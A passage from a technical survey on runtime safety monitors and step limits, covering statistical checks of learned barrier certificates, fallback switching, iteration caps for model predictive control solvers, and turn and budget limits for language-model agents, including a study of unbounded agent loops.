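Unlike the calculation for three crossings in a row, this guarantee does not require independent errors. Stricter limits also add fairly little delay. Reducing α from 5 to 1 per cent raises the threshold to 100, which a steady factor of 1.2 reaches at step 26. But the limit applies to one run of the test. If the vehicle restarts the test on each of 1,000 trips a day, a 5 per cent limit allows up to 50 false alarms a day on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5 per cent, designers could divide α by 1,000. This would raise the threshold to 20,000, which a steady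 factor of 1.2 would reach at step 55.

### Checking a learned safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, used this method to test a safety argument while the system that relied on it was running. A barrier certificate is a version of the barrier function for systems with random disturbances. It gives every state a number *B* that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of *B*. A robot that starts at *B* = 0.05 therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe.

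When engineers learn *B* from data, the condition that it does not rise on average may be false from the start, or may become false when the environment changes. The monitor tests that condition with the factor

E = 1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before it sees the change. If λ is 10 and *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the factor is 1.2. If *B* falls to 0.08 instead, the factor is 0.8. The monitor bets more when *B* has recently been rising steadily and nothing when it has been falling. It never bets more than 1/B, which keeps the factor from going negative.

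Cao and colleagues also varied the alarm boundary during a run. The standard boundary stays at 1/α. The "patient" boundary, their default, starts at about 55 times that level and falls to 1/α by the end, so brief early disturbances are less likely to set off an alarm. An "impatient" boundary starts at about 37 per cent of 1/α and rises to it. This catches faults sooner, but the false-alarm probability may exceed α.

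The first tests used two simulated systems with valid certificates. Each system ran 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, with the false-alarm limit, α, set at 5 per cent. In one system, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent of runs with the standard boundary and 0.1 per cent with the default. The other system had no false alarms. These rates are well below the limit, which suggests that the monitor could be more sensitive without exceeding it.

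They then tested two invalid certificates. One had been valid until a new disturbance began at step 100, and the other was a neural network that had been wrong from the start. With the default boundary, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for about 80 per cent of starting states in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. With a simpler monitor, which watched only how far *B* had risen since the start, it did so for 18 and 24 per cent. However, measuring the alarm rate for one starting state takes many runs, and a working robot has only its current run. In both cases, the monitor detected the invalid certificate in only about 47 per cent of individual runs.

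Cao and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced faults by rotating the arm's commands, adding a zone in which small commands had no effect, or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run was unsafe if the arm left its workspace. When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints. The table gives the results for the 180 runs with faults, with α at 10 per cent. The limit for the impatient boundary is calculated from the formula in the paper.

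| Alarm boundary | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 | 12 |
| Impatient | 27% | 19 | 10 |
| Standard | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 | 12 |

The boundary with the weakest guarantee gave the best safety result. No alarms occurred in 30 runs without faults, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent. In most of the remaining unsafe runs, the fault pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence could accumulate. Computing *B* and updating the test took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1 per cent of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

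An alarm from this monitor means that the data no longer support the certificate, not that harm is imminent. When the new disturbance invalidated the first certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but none of the million runs left the safe set. Even a valid certificate allows some chance of leaving the safe set, so a robot can be heading out of it while the data still support the certificate. A monitor that tracks the distance to an obstacle is therefore still necessary alongside this one.

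### From a log entry to a full stop

Weak evidence may justify a mild response long before it justifies stopping the machine.

| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the crossing | The evidence is weak or the possible harm is small | Nobody may read the log in time |
| Warn an operator | The operator has time to act | People learn to ignore frequent warnings |
| Slow down | Lower speed gains time and reduces harm | A faulty policy stays in control |
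| Switch to the fallback | Harm could come before a person could react | A false alarm interrupts the work |
| Ask a person to decide | The system can wait safely for an answer | The person may be absent or distracted |

The cost rule can set a threshold for each response. Suppose a missed fault does 100 units of harm, a needless stop does 1 and a needless slowdown does 0.1. Suppose also that stopping prevents all the harm from a fault and slowing prevents half of it. Slowing is then better than doing nothing once the probability of a fault exceeds 1 in 501. Stopping is better than slowing only above about 1 in 57, whereas the threshold for stopping would be 1 in 101 if it were the only option. Adding a less disruptive response therefore lets the monitor act earlier and stop the vehicle less often.

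Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This avoids an abrupt switch, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left around a pallet and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it.

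Asking a person works well when the decision can wait, as with a doubtful loan, but badly when the person has to notice the problem unprompted. The operator of the Uber car was its main protection in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. She was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the impact. The software alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she braked only after the collision. The NTSB also found that Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one followed procedures.

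### Handing control back

Suppose the fallback takes over when the vehicle is 2.1 metres from an obstacle and hands back control at the same distance. Sensor noise of a few centimetres could then switch control back and forth many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that such switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Its remedy is a minimum dwell time during which the fallback must stay in control.

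Jäger and colleagues use the machine's state to decide when the fallback should return control, because a fixed time may be too long for a small disturbance. They tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated a region around the path in which the fallback was certain to steady the robot, and a score that rises with the square of the robot's deviation from the path. The fallback returns control only when the score falls below a set fraction of its value at the region's edge. If the fraction is a quarter, the robot must come within half the distance from the path to the edge.

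Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, look ahead instead. Their neural network controlled voltage in a small electricity grid. The fallback takes over if the network's next command could lead to an unsafe state or one from which the fallback could not recover. The network gets control back only if that condition is likely to stay false for at least *m* more steps. In terms of a barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the safe set, the main test is

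h ≥ m × η × |ḣ|,

where η is the length of a step and ḣ is the rate at which *h* is changing. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle closing on an obstacle at 1 m/s would need a margin of at least one metre. Damare and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, because a premature return is not dangerous in itself as long as the takeover check keeps running. A stricter rule would reduce switching further, but it might leave the fallback in control longer than necessary.

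Another reason to be stricter about returning control is that a policy that has just caused a takeover is more likely to be faulty than one that hasn't, so the same sensor reading should be trusted less after the takeover than before it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) proposes retraining the network while the fallback is in control, so that it causes fewer takeovers afterwards. But if the network learns only from the fallback's actions, it may imitate the fallback and lose the performance that justified using the network.

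The right test for returning control also depends on why the monitor took it away. If a worker was in the vehicle's path, the danger ends once the worker has walked clear. If the alarm was about a barrier certificate, engineers need to repair the certificate or the policy first, because a return to a normal position does not make the certificate valid again. According to the ASTM standard, returning control may sometimes be impossible or undesirable.

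### When the fallback is unsafe

Switching to the fallback helps only when the system is in what Damare and colleagues call a recoverable state, where the fallback can still keep it safe. If the monitor acts when a vehicle is already too close to an obstacle to stop, the vehicle will still hit it, though at a lower speed.

A fallback can also create a new danger. On the Qantas flight, computers in the certified control system pitched the aircraft down in response to bad data from a single unit. Stopping a warehouse vehicle suddenly may be safe in an empty aisle but not with a forklift following it. Suppose one emergency stop in 50 causes an accident as harmful as a missed fault. With the earlier cost ratio of 100 to 1, the break-even probability for stopping rises from 1 in 101 to 3 in 101. Designers who ignore this risk will set the trigger too low and cause accidents by intervening too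 often.

Several fallbacks can cover more situations than one. The ASTM standard requires a priority scheme for choosing among available fallbacks and suggests picking the one with the lowest-risk outcome. It also recommends that a fallback notify the monitor when it cannot work. Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot two fallbacks with different settings, such as speed and how far ahead along the path they aimed. The learned policy may continue as long as at least one fallback could recover from the state that the policy's next command would lead to. During a recovery, the monitor may switch only to a fallback that recovers faster, which prevents endless switching.

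The arrangement kept the robot within its safety limit when the team injected faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. But both fallbacks used the same steering method and the same estimate of the robot's position, so an error in that estimate could cause errors in both fallbacks and the monitor.

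## How many steps should an optimiser be allowed?

A monitor may also have to intervene because a decision is late. Many controllers choose their actions by iterative optimisation. A program called a solver starts with a guess and gives it a score, where lower is better. It then repeatedly makes small changes that should lower the score.

Suppose the best speed for the warehouse vehicle is 1.6 m/s, and the solver starts at zero and halves its error at every step. Its first four steps give 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 m/s, and later steps get closer to 1.6 without reaching it. Engineers say a solver has converged when further steps barely change its answer. But if the vehicle needs a new speed every 5 milliseconds and each step takes 1 millisecond, the solver has to stop after five steps, at 1.55 m/s.

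Designers can stop a solver with a convergence tolerance, a step cap or a time limit. A convergence tolerance stops the solver once its estimated error is small enough. This is the only one of the three that concerns the quality of the answer, but it does not limit the number of steps. A time limit guarantees a prompt answer, but the number of steps then depends on how busy the processor is, so the same situation can lead to different decisions. A step cap avoids this, and it also limits the delay if engineers know the longest time a step can take.

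A solver that has reached its cap may have a good answer or a useless one. In the example above, five steps remove 97 per cent of the error. On a harder problem, where each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error, five steps remove only 5 per cent.

### Model predictive control

Step caps are especially important in model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller repeatedly plans a limited time ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from new measurements (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The warehouse vehicle might plan its speed and steering for the next two seconds, follow the plan for a tenth of a second, then make a new one. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, such as the minimum distance from the shelves. Engineers usually call the solver's steps iterations, which avoids confusion with the steps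 of the plan.

The number of iterations can vary a lot from one plan to the next. MathWorks' *Use Suboptimal Solution in Fast MPC Applications*, a guide for users of its control software, says that when there are constraints, the number of iterations its standard solver will need cannot be predicted. In the guide's simulated example, the solver took 5.8 iterations on average and 21 at most. Capping it at three caused no significant loss of performance. If each iteration took just under 30 milliseconds, three would fit within the controller's 100-millisecond interval, but 21 could take about 630 milliseconds. However, the simulated system was stable, meaning it would settle down even without control, so a poor plan could do only limited harm.

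An optimiser's slowest runs can take far more iterations than its typical ones. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) compares two controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone, one that ignored the delay in the drone's motors and one that modelled it. Both took a median of 25 iterations per plan, but at the 99th percentile the first took 4,000 and the second about 726. The first also reached its iteration limit 15 times, compared with three for the second. The first had a slightly shorter median time per command, so a designer who looked only at typical speed would have chosen it. The second may have had fewer slow runs because plans that allow for the motor delay match the drone's real motion better, making each plan a better starting point for the next. The recorded data are consistent with this explanation but can't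 confirm it.

### The controller that stopped after four iterations

Jones, Zeilinger and Richter, in *Real-time online Model Predictive Control*, show how a cap can make a system unstable. Their example has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should bring to zero with a control action *u*. At each interval they change to

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + x₂ + u and x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.5u.

The controller must keep x₁ between −5 and 5, x₂ between −5 and 1, and *u* between −1 and 1. Without control, x₁ grows by 20 per cent at each interval when x₂ is zero. If it starts at 1, it passes its limit of 5 at the ninth interval.

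The controller brought both quantities to zero when the solver finished each plan, but the system became unstable when the solver stopped after four iterations. Jones and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

The usual proof that a model predictive controller is stable treats the cost of the current plan as a measure of how far the system is from its target. If that cost falls at every interval, the system must approach the target. A finished plan guarantees this fall, but an unfinished one may not, even if the solver started from a good plan. Many solvers use interior-point methods, which add a penalty to the cost near each constraint and gradually weaken it. Suppose the starting plan has a cost of 8 and a penalty of 4, and the solver stops at a plan with a cost of 9 and a penalty of 1. The solver has reduced the total from 12 to 10, but the cost that matters for stability has risen.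 A penalty that never fades can also make the system settle slightly away from its target.

The second problem is that the plan can stop being feasible. A gust of wind or an error in the model can move the system off its planned path, so that continuing with the plan would break a constraint. The solver may not be able to repair the plan in the few iterations it has.

Jones and colleagues then controlled the same system with a method that allowed for disturbances and required the cost to fall. This method also stopped after four iterations, but this time the system stayed stable and followed a nearly optimal path.

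### Calculating a sufficient number of iterations

For some problems, engineers can work out before the system runs how many iterations will always be enough. *Computational Complexity Certification for Real-Time MPC With Input Constraints* (Richter, Jones and Morari, 2012) does this for the fast gradient method, which Yurii Nesterov developed in 1983. An ordinary gradient method moves from the current plan in the direction that reduces the objective function fastest. The fast version first continues a little way in the direction of its previous move, which takes almost no extra computation and greatly reduces the number of iterations on difficult problems.

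The formula and its proof are in an earlier paper, *Real-Time Input-Constrained MPC Using Fast Gradient Methods*, by Richter, Jones and Morari. Let δ be the largest possible gap between the cost of the starting plan and that of the best plan, and let ε be the gap that the designers will accept at the end. Let κ be the condition number, which is the cost function's greatest curvature divided by its least. A high condition number means that the cost changes steeply in some directions and gently in others, which slows the solver down. The sufficient number of iterations is the smaller of

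ln(2δ/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/√κ) and √κ × (√(8δ/ε) − 2),

each rounded up.

The first expression comes from an upper limit on the error that starts at 2δ and is multiplied by 1 − 1/√κ at every iteration. The limit starts at twice the cost gap δ because the proof also has to account for the distance between the starting plan and the best one.

With a condition number of 100, an initial gap of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the factor is 0.9 and the limit starts at 20. The first expression is 7.601/0.1054, or 72.1, which rounds up to 73. The second gives 875, so 73 iterations are enough. Changing the tolerance to 0.001 would raise the number to 94, and changing the condition number to 10,000 instead would raise it to 757.

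This calculation assumes a warm start, in which the solver begins from the previous plan. δ is then hard to find, because engineers have to search for the worst gap over every state the system could be in. With a cold start, the solver begins from the same fixed plan each time, and engineers can calculate a limit on the initial error from the size of the permitted control range. If that limit is 10, a related formula gives 62 iterations rather than 73, because the cold-start limit needs no doubling. In practice, though, a warm start may begin with a much smaller error.

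Engineers can convert iterations into time. For a plan with *N* intervals and *m* controls, each iteration takes about 2(Nm)² + 7Nm arithmetic operations. With ten intervals and two controls, each iteration takes 940 operations, so 73 iterations take about 69,000. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would finish them in about 70 microseconds.

### Where the bound applies

The formula covers linear systems with a quadratic cost and limits only on the controls, so it doesn't cover the four-iteration example, which also limits the states x₁ and x₂. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues explain why limits on the state are harder to handle in *Embedded Predictive Control on an FPGA using the Fast Gradient Method*. When each control has its own minimum and maximum, the solver can correct an unacceptable plan by clipping each control separately. A limit on the state involves many controls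 at once, so finding the nearest acceptable plan becomes as hard as the original problem.

Giselsson (2012), in *Execution time certification for gradient-based optimization in model predictive control*, avoids this by solving the dual problem, in which the solver adjusts a penalty for violating each constraint. He derives separate bounds for the error in the plan and for how far it can break a constraint. Halving the permitted violation roughly doubles the number of iterations. The bounds also grow without limit as the starting state approaches the edge of the region where a feasible plan exists. This is a drawback because a good plan matters most near that edge.

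A bound gives a number of iterations that is enough, though the solver may need fewer. For interior-point methods, the bound is usually far higher than the number needed in practice. Bounds for fast gradient methods can be much closer. Jones and colleagues describe a power converter controller for which the bound guaranteed a plan within 125 microseconds, and the solver took less than 50, on a chip costing about $10. Jerez and colleagues designed a circuit that could produce more than a million plans a second for a model of an atomic force microscope, and proved that rounding errors would not build up indefinitely.

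Even a bound that is close to the real number guarantees only that the plan's cost is nearly as low as possible according to the controller's model. If the model underestimates the vehicle's braking distance, 73 iterations will produce an accurate solution to the wrong problem. (Step caps for language-model agents have no comparable formula behind them.)

### Plans that are usable whenever the solver stops

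Designers can instead make sure that the solver always has an acceptable plan to return. The vehicle can build one from the previous interval's plan by removing the action it has just carried out, moving the others forward and adding a safe action at the end. In *Real-time MPC*, Zeilinger, Jones and colleagues use this shifted plan as a warm start and let the solver replace it only with a feasible plan whose objective value is no higher.

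The vehicle then stays stable however early the solver stops. Let V be the cost of the old plan and ℓ the part of that cost due to the action just carried out. With a suitable final action, the shifted plan costs at most V − ℓ, so

cost of the new plan ≤ cost of the shifted plan ≤ V − ℓ.

If the old plan cost 10 and its first action accounted for 2, the shifted plan costs at most 8. The solver might reduce that to 7.5 or have no time to improve it. If it stops at a plan that costs 9, the controller discards that plan and uses the shifted one. The cost falls in all three cases, which the unstable controller did not ensure.

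A disturbance can still make the shifted plan infeasible. Zeilinger and colleagues therefore plan with slightly stricter constraints, leaving room for any disturbance up to a known size. They tested the method on a simulated system with 12 state variables and three controls. Five iterations took 2 milliseconds, and performance was on average less than 1 per cent worse than with full optimisation, which took about 44 iterations. The guarantee doesn't hold for disturbances larger than the designers assumed.

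Nonlinear systems are harder, because the solver often uses a simplified model that matches the real one only once the solver has converged. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that the system remains stable when the solver stops early, provided the plan is feasible and improves on the previous plan shifted forward one time step. The paper also bounds how far an unfinished plan can violate the constraints, so designers can tighten them by that amount.

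Without such conditions, stopping early can make control much worse. *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports simulations of a real-time iteration method, which makes a single round of improvement at each interval instead of solving the problem fully. The method became unstable in 12 of 100 scenarios. Its control cost was 17.5 per cent above that of full optimisation on average and 6.9 times as high in the worst case. The paper's alternative uses a trained neural network to set up a small optimisation problem that enforces the hard limits. This was stable in all 100 scenarios, had a control cost 4.7 per cent above that of full optimisation and was about 21 times as fast as the real-time iteration method. A network that chose the actions directly, without solving the small optimisation problem, was stable in only 73 scenarios and broke hard limits.

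### Robust-to-early-termination control

A processor that also runs other programs may not know in advance how much time it can give the solver. *Robust to Early Termination Model Predictive Control*, by Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, presents a method for this situation. The solver moves the plan gradually towards the best one, while a barrier term in the cost function pushes it away from any constraint it approaches, so the plan stays feasible throughout. When time runs out, the controller uses either the new plan or the shifted old one, whichever has the lower cost.

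In a simulation of an F-16's pitch control, full optimisation could take about 380 milliseconds, so the computer could run it only every 400 milliseconds. The total cost was then 1.52 times that of an ideal computer that finished a plan every 100 milliseconds. The new method did better by producing an unfinished plan every 100 milliseconds, with a total cost only 1.08 times the ideal.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that keeps a system stable even after a single iteration. They gave both methods a random amount of time, under 100 milliseconds. In 2,000 simulated runs, the earlier method broke a constraint about 13 per cent of the time, and theirs never did. A controller that keeps a system stable can therefore still need a separate check on its constraints.

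The original proof assumed that the plan changes continuously, but a computer updates it in discrete steps, and a large step can cross a constraint before the barrier term has any effect. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) measured this in 1,000 simulated drone flights per setting.

| Setting for the size of each jump | Flights that broke a constraint |
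|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| Almost zero | 0% |
| Adjusted to the distance from the constraints | 0% |

The solver hardly improved on its starting plan when its jumps were almost zero. The adjusted version takes large jumps when the constraints are far away and small ones when they are close. If the plan lands exactly on a constraint, the jump size falls to zero and the solver makes no more progress until the next interval. In a simulation where the solver had only half of each interval, performance was less than 0.3 per cent worse than with full optimisation.

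Amiri and Hosseinzadeh also flew a real drone. The solver averaged 37 iterations per plan, and the drone reached its target without breaking a constraint. However, a powerful desktop computer did the calculations, so the flights did not show how well the method would work on a small onboard processor. *REAP-T* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for the method, argues that it is mature enough to become a standard tool, but one small drone controlled from a desktop is limited evidence for that.

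Designers may also want to change a cap during operation, for instance when another program needs the processor. *Uniting Iteration Limits for Mixed-Integer Quadratic MPC* (2026) gives conditions under which a controller can switch between caps and remain stable. It covers problems that include yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left. Solvers for these problems need one cap on the number of combinations they explore and another on the iterations they spend on each. Caps of 50 and 100 would allow up to 5,000 iterations in total.

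### When is another step worth taking?

An anytime algorithm keeps the best answer it has found so far, so it can return that answer whenever it has to stop. The warehouse planner could work this way, replacing its path whenever it finds a better one. Its designers can then let the number of steps depend on the situation, with the planner continuing as long as the expected gain from more steps is greater than the loss from the delay.

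Suppose that records from earlier trips show how the path's merit score usually rises during a search, and that the delay from each 1,000 steps is as bad as losing 0.03 from the score.

| Steps | Average score | Gain from the last 1,000 steps | Score minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.600 | – | 0.570 |
| 2,000 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.640 |
| 3,000 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.660 |
| 4,000 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.655 |
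| 5,000 | 0.788 | 0.013 | 0.638 |

The planner should stop after 3,000 steps, because the next 1,000 would add only 0.025 to the score, less than the 0.03 penalty for the extra delay. A fixed cap of 5,000 would produce a better path, but the delay would make the decision worse overall.

The planner can stop too soon if it looks only one block ahead. Suppose the next 1,000 steps will probably find nothing, but the 1,000 after that will probably reveal a route through another aisle, worth 0.1. The first block alone doesn't justify its penalty of 0.03, but the two together justify their combined penalty of 0.06. The planner should therefore compare gain and penalty over several stopping points.

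The rule also depends on how much harm delay does. A controller that must send a command every 5 milliseconds gains nothing by sending it after 3 milliseconds, unless another program needs the processor or the machine has to save power. Without those constraints, it should use all the time it safely can, as long as it has a usable answer at the deadline.

Estimating the gain takes time too. If an estimate takes as long as 200 steps and the planner makes one after every 100 steps, it will spend two-thirds of its time deciding whether to continue. Working out whether the estimate is worthwhile would take still more time.

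Designers can avoid most of this extra time by doing the estimation in advance. The planner then only has to look up its current step count and score in a table, which takes almost no time. It can also check less often. An estimate that takes as long as 50 steps adds 5 per cent to the running time if the planner makes it once every 1,000 steps. When the gain varies little from one search to the next, a fixed cap on the number of steps may be just as good.

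The table's forecasts are based on past searches. If new shelving makes good paths harder to find, the planner may stop just before its results would have started to improve. The designers need to keep checking the table against recent searches. They also need a hard cap on the number of steps, in case the table keeps predicting a gain that never comes.

### What to record at the cap

When the solver reaches its cap, the monitor should record that and also how much the plan breaks any constraint, how far it may be from the best plan, how much the last iteration changed it, and how often the solver has reached the cap recently. Reaching the cap doesn't by itself show whether the plan was good enough to use.

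Constraint violation comes first, because it determines whether the vehicle can use the plan. The monitor should calculate it with the most accurate model available, because a plan can satisfy the constraints in the solver's simplified model and still take the vehicle too close to a shelf.

A solver can't measure its remaining error directly, because the cost of the best plan is unknown. Some methods, including those that solve the dual problem, also produce a lower bound on that cost. If the current plan has a cost of 10.4 and the lower bound is 10, the plan is at most 0.4 worse than the best. A wide gap between the two is less informative, because the plan could be poor or the bound could be far below the best cost.

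The change in the last iteration is easy to measure, but it can make a slow solver look as if it has converged when it is still far from the best plan. If each iteration removes 10 per cent of the error, the remaining error is nine times the last change. If each removes only 1 per cent, the remaining error is 99 times the last change.

The share of plans that reach the cap shows whether the cap suits current conditions. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026), a paper on managing energy use in buildings, sorts every solver run by whether it met the desired tolerance, met a looser but acceptable one, or reached the cap of 300 iterations. Separating the two tolerances is useful because a solver may start missing the stricter one well before it starts hitting the cap. If the warehouse vehicle's solver used to reach its cap once a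 day and now reaches it once a minute, the layout may have changed or the model may have become less accurate.

The designers also have to decide what the controller does when the solver reaches its cap. By default, MathWorks' controller raises an error flag and holds its last output, and engineers must enable the option to use the unfinished plan. In a tenth of a second, a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s would move another 20 centimetres on its old command. That may be acceptable once, but not for ten intervals in a row. The previous plan, shifted forward by one step, is usually a better substitute because it at least includes the braking or turning that the vehicle was about to do. If the solver keeps reaching its cap, the monitor should slow the vehicle or switch to the fallback.

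### Decision steps and learning updates

A cap on decision steps limits how long a system works on one choice, while a cap on learning updates limits how often, or how far, new data can change the model behind all its later choices. The designers of the warehouse vehicle might allow 5,000 steps for each path and 100 updates to the speed policy each night. The neural network on NASA's F-15 calculated each correction from its weights without a search, so a cap on decision steps would not have limited its learning.

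Stopping a search too early usually produces one poor plan, which the vehicle replaces a moment later. A bad learning update affects every decision until engineers or further learning correct it. Stopping learning early is therefore often the cautious choice, but stopping a search early is cautious only if the vehicle has an acceptable plan to fall back on.

Learning can also invalidate a cap on decision steps. Suppose an MPC controller updates its vehicle model from recent trips, and the update raises the condition number from 100 to 400. With the same initial gap and tolerance as before, the number of iterations that guarantees an accurate plan rises from 73 to 149. A solver capped at 73 will still stop on time, but its plan is no longer guaranteed to be accurate. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the bound after each update or allow only models for which the old cap is still enough.

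## Do step limits work for language-model agents?

For some numerical optimisers, engineers can prove that a certain number of iterations will be enough. They can't do this for a language-model agent, because each step depends on text a model has just generated and on what the agent's tools return.

In the agent that orders supplies for the warehouse, a program sends the language model its instructions and a request for more gloves. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. The program runs the search, adds the result to the context (the text the model receives each time) and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call. If that never happens, only a limit in the program can stop the agent.

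| Limit on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An endless series of model calls | A single turn that starts hundreds of tool calls |
| Tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) | A context that keeps growing | A paid tool that returns very little text |
| Time | A tool that never responds | Many fast, expensive calls |
| Money | Overspending on models and tools | A free action that does harm when repeated |
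| Retries | Repeated attempts at one failing call | Failures spread over many different calls |

Designers usually need limits on several quantities, because limiting one can leave another almost unconstrained. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context, and the model reads the whole context every turn. It reads 820,000 tokens over 40 turns and 3.24 million over 80, so doubling the turn limit almost quadruples the number of tokens the model can read.

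### Loops with no limit

Most frameworks for building agents include a turn limit. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum. But developers can leave such limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these mistakes in 6,549 public Python agent projects.

The researchers built a tool that reads a project's code without running it. The tool traces each path by which a model's output could lead back to another model call and checks whether a limit applies to that path. It found 340 possible problems, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

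That is fewer than one project in a hundred, but the true number is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues checked alerts from two other detection methods, they found seven loops that their own tool had missed. The language-model filter was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs. The reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, which shows that these agents could run without limit, but the study did not measure how often they do.

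One of the 68 is in the open-source project Bisheng, where the loop works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. It reads a field in the reply that records why the model stopped writing.
3. If the reason was a request for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. It goes back to the first step, and keeps doing so for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

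Only the model's output can end the loop. The "break" command in the code ends only an inner loop over the tool requests in a single reply. Each round makes the conversation longer, so each call costs more than the last. Hou and colleagues point out that an attacker could write a request or a document that keeps such an agent running.

Retries cause the same problem. LiteRAG asks the model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the reply or rejects the plan, with no limit on attempts. Retry loops like this were the most common type, making up 17 of the 68 cases. Another 16 were tool-call loops like Bisheng's. One of these, in an assistant published by NVIDIA, responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. A further 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

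### Why the limit must cover the whole path

Suppose the ordering agent may take ten turns before a second model checks the order. If anything is wrong, the second model sends the order back and the agent gets another ten turns. If the second model never approves the order, the agent can run forever without exceeding its ten-turn limit. Limiting the agent to five attempts would cap the total at 50 turns.

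Nested retries multiply in the same way. If the tool, the agent and the program that starts the agent each allow three attempts, a failing request can go out 27 times. This matters most when the request has an effect outside the agent, such as placing an order. If a supplier's website accepts an order but fails to send a confirmation, each retry could buy more gloves.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget and pass it on when one agent hands work to another. The simplest way is to give each original request a single budget and deduct every model call and tool call from it, whichever agent makes the call. A single budget is also easier to check. In the six false alarms, a limit did cover the loop, but the tool missed it because it was somewhere such as a default setting or a counter outside the loop.

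### Forcing an answer at the cap

*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must give an answer when it reaches its step limit, instead of stopping and returning nothing. The agent answers multiple-choice questions about long videos by calling tools that transcribe speech, read on-screen text or inspect selected frames. With some models, it got stuck repeating nearly the same calls, and the useless results filled its context and made its planning worse.

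The agent was limited to 125 steps. This allowed only about 42 tool calls, because each call used three steps: the model's turn, the message containing the call and the running of the tool. When too few steps remained for another call, the program switched off the tools, so the agent could only write an answer. The program also sent warnings when the agent had used 65, 80 and 90 per cent of its steps, with instructions to stop repeating checks, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer.

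Yang and colleagues tested this on 217 questions that the agent had failed to answer when using Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a different model, Kimi K2.6, for the test and ran each setting once.

| Cap (steps) | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval | Average tokens | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 41.9% | 35.5–48.4% | 37,500 | 0 |
| 100 | 42.9% | 36.4–49.3% | 37,800 | 0 |
| 125 | 43.8% | 37.3–50.2% | 42,000 | 0 |
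| 150 | 42.9% | 36.4–49.3% | 44,700 | 0 |

Accuracy was highest with a limit of 125 steps and no better with 150, but the best and worst settings differed by only four questions, so the results don't show that a limit of 125 is better than a limit of 75, which used 11 per cent fewer tokens.

The forced answer does not explain the whole improvement either. Without the warnings, accuracy was 35.0 per cent, and 32 of the 217 runs still ended with no answer, 29 of them because they had used up their budget. The warnings therefore added 8.8 percentage points to accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 15.2), and they reduced average token use by about 12 per cent.

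Forcing an answer can only raise the benchmark score, because a missing answer counts as wrong. Outside a benchmark, a wrong answer may be worse than none. If forced answers are right 44 per cent of the time, about the same as answers on these questions overall, forcing one is worthwhile only when the benefit of a right answer is at least 1.3 times the harm of a wrong one. The program should also label the answer as forced, so that the user knows the agent ran out of steps.

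### Doubling the cap

Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gave agents a larger budget of 40 messages each. The agents searched research papers to answer questions about medical treatments. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a recent systematic review, a structured summary of all the relevant studies. In the harder version, Gumus hid the review and blocked papers published after the reviewers' search. In 43 of 160 runs, the agent reached the message limit without submitting an answer and scored zero.

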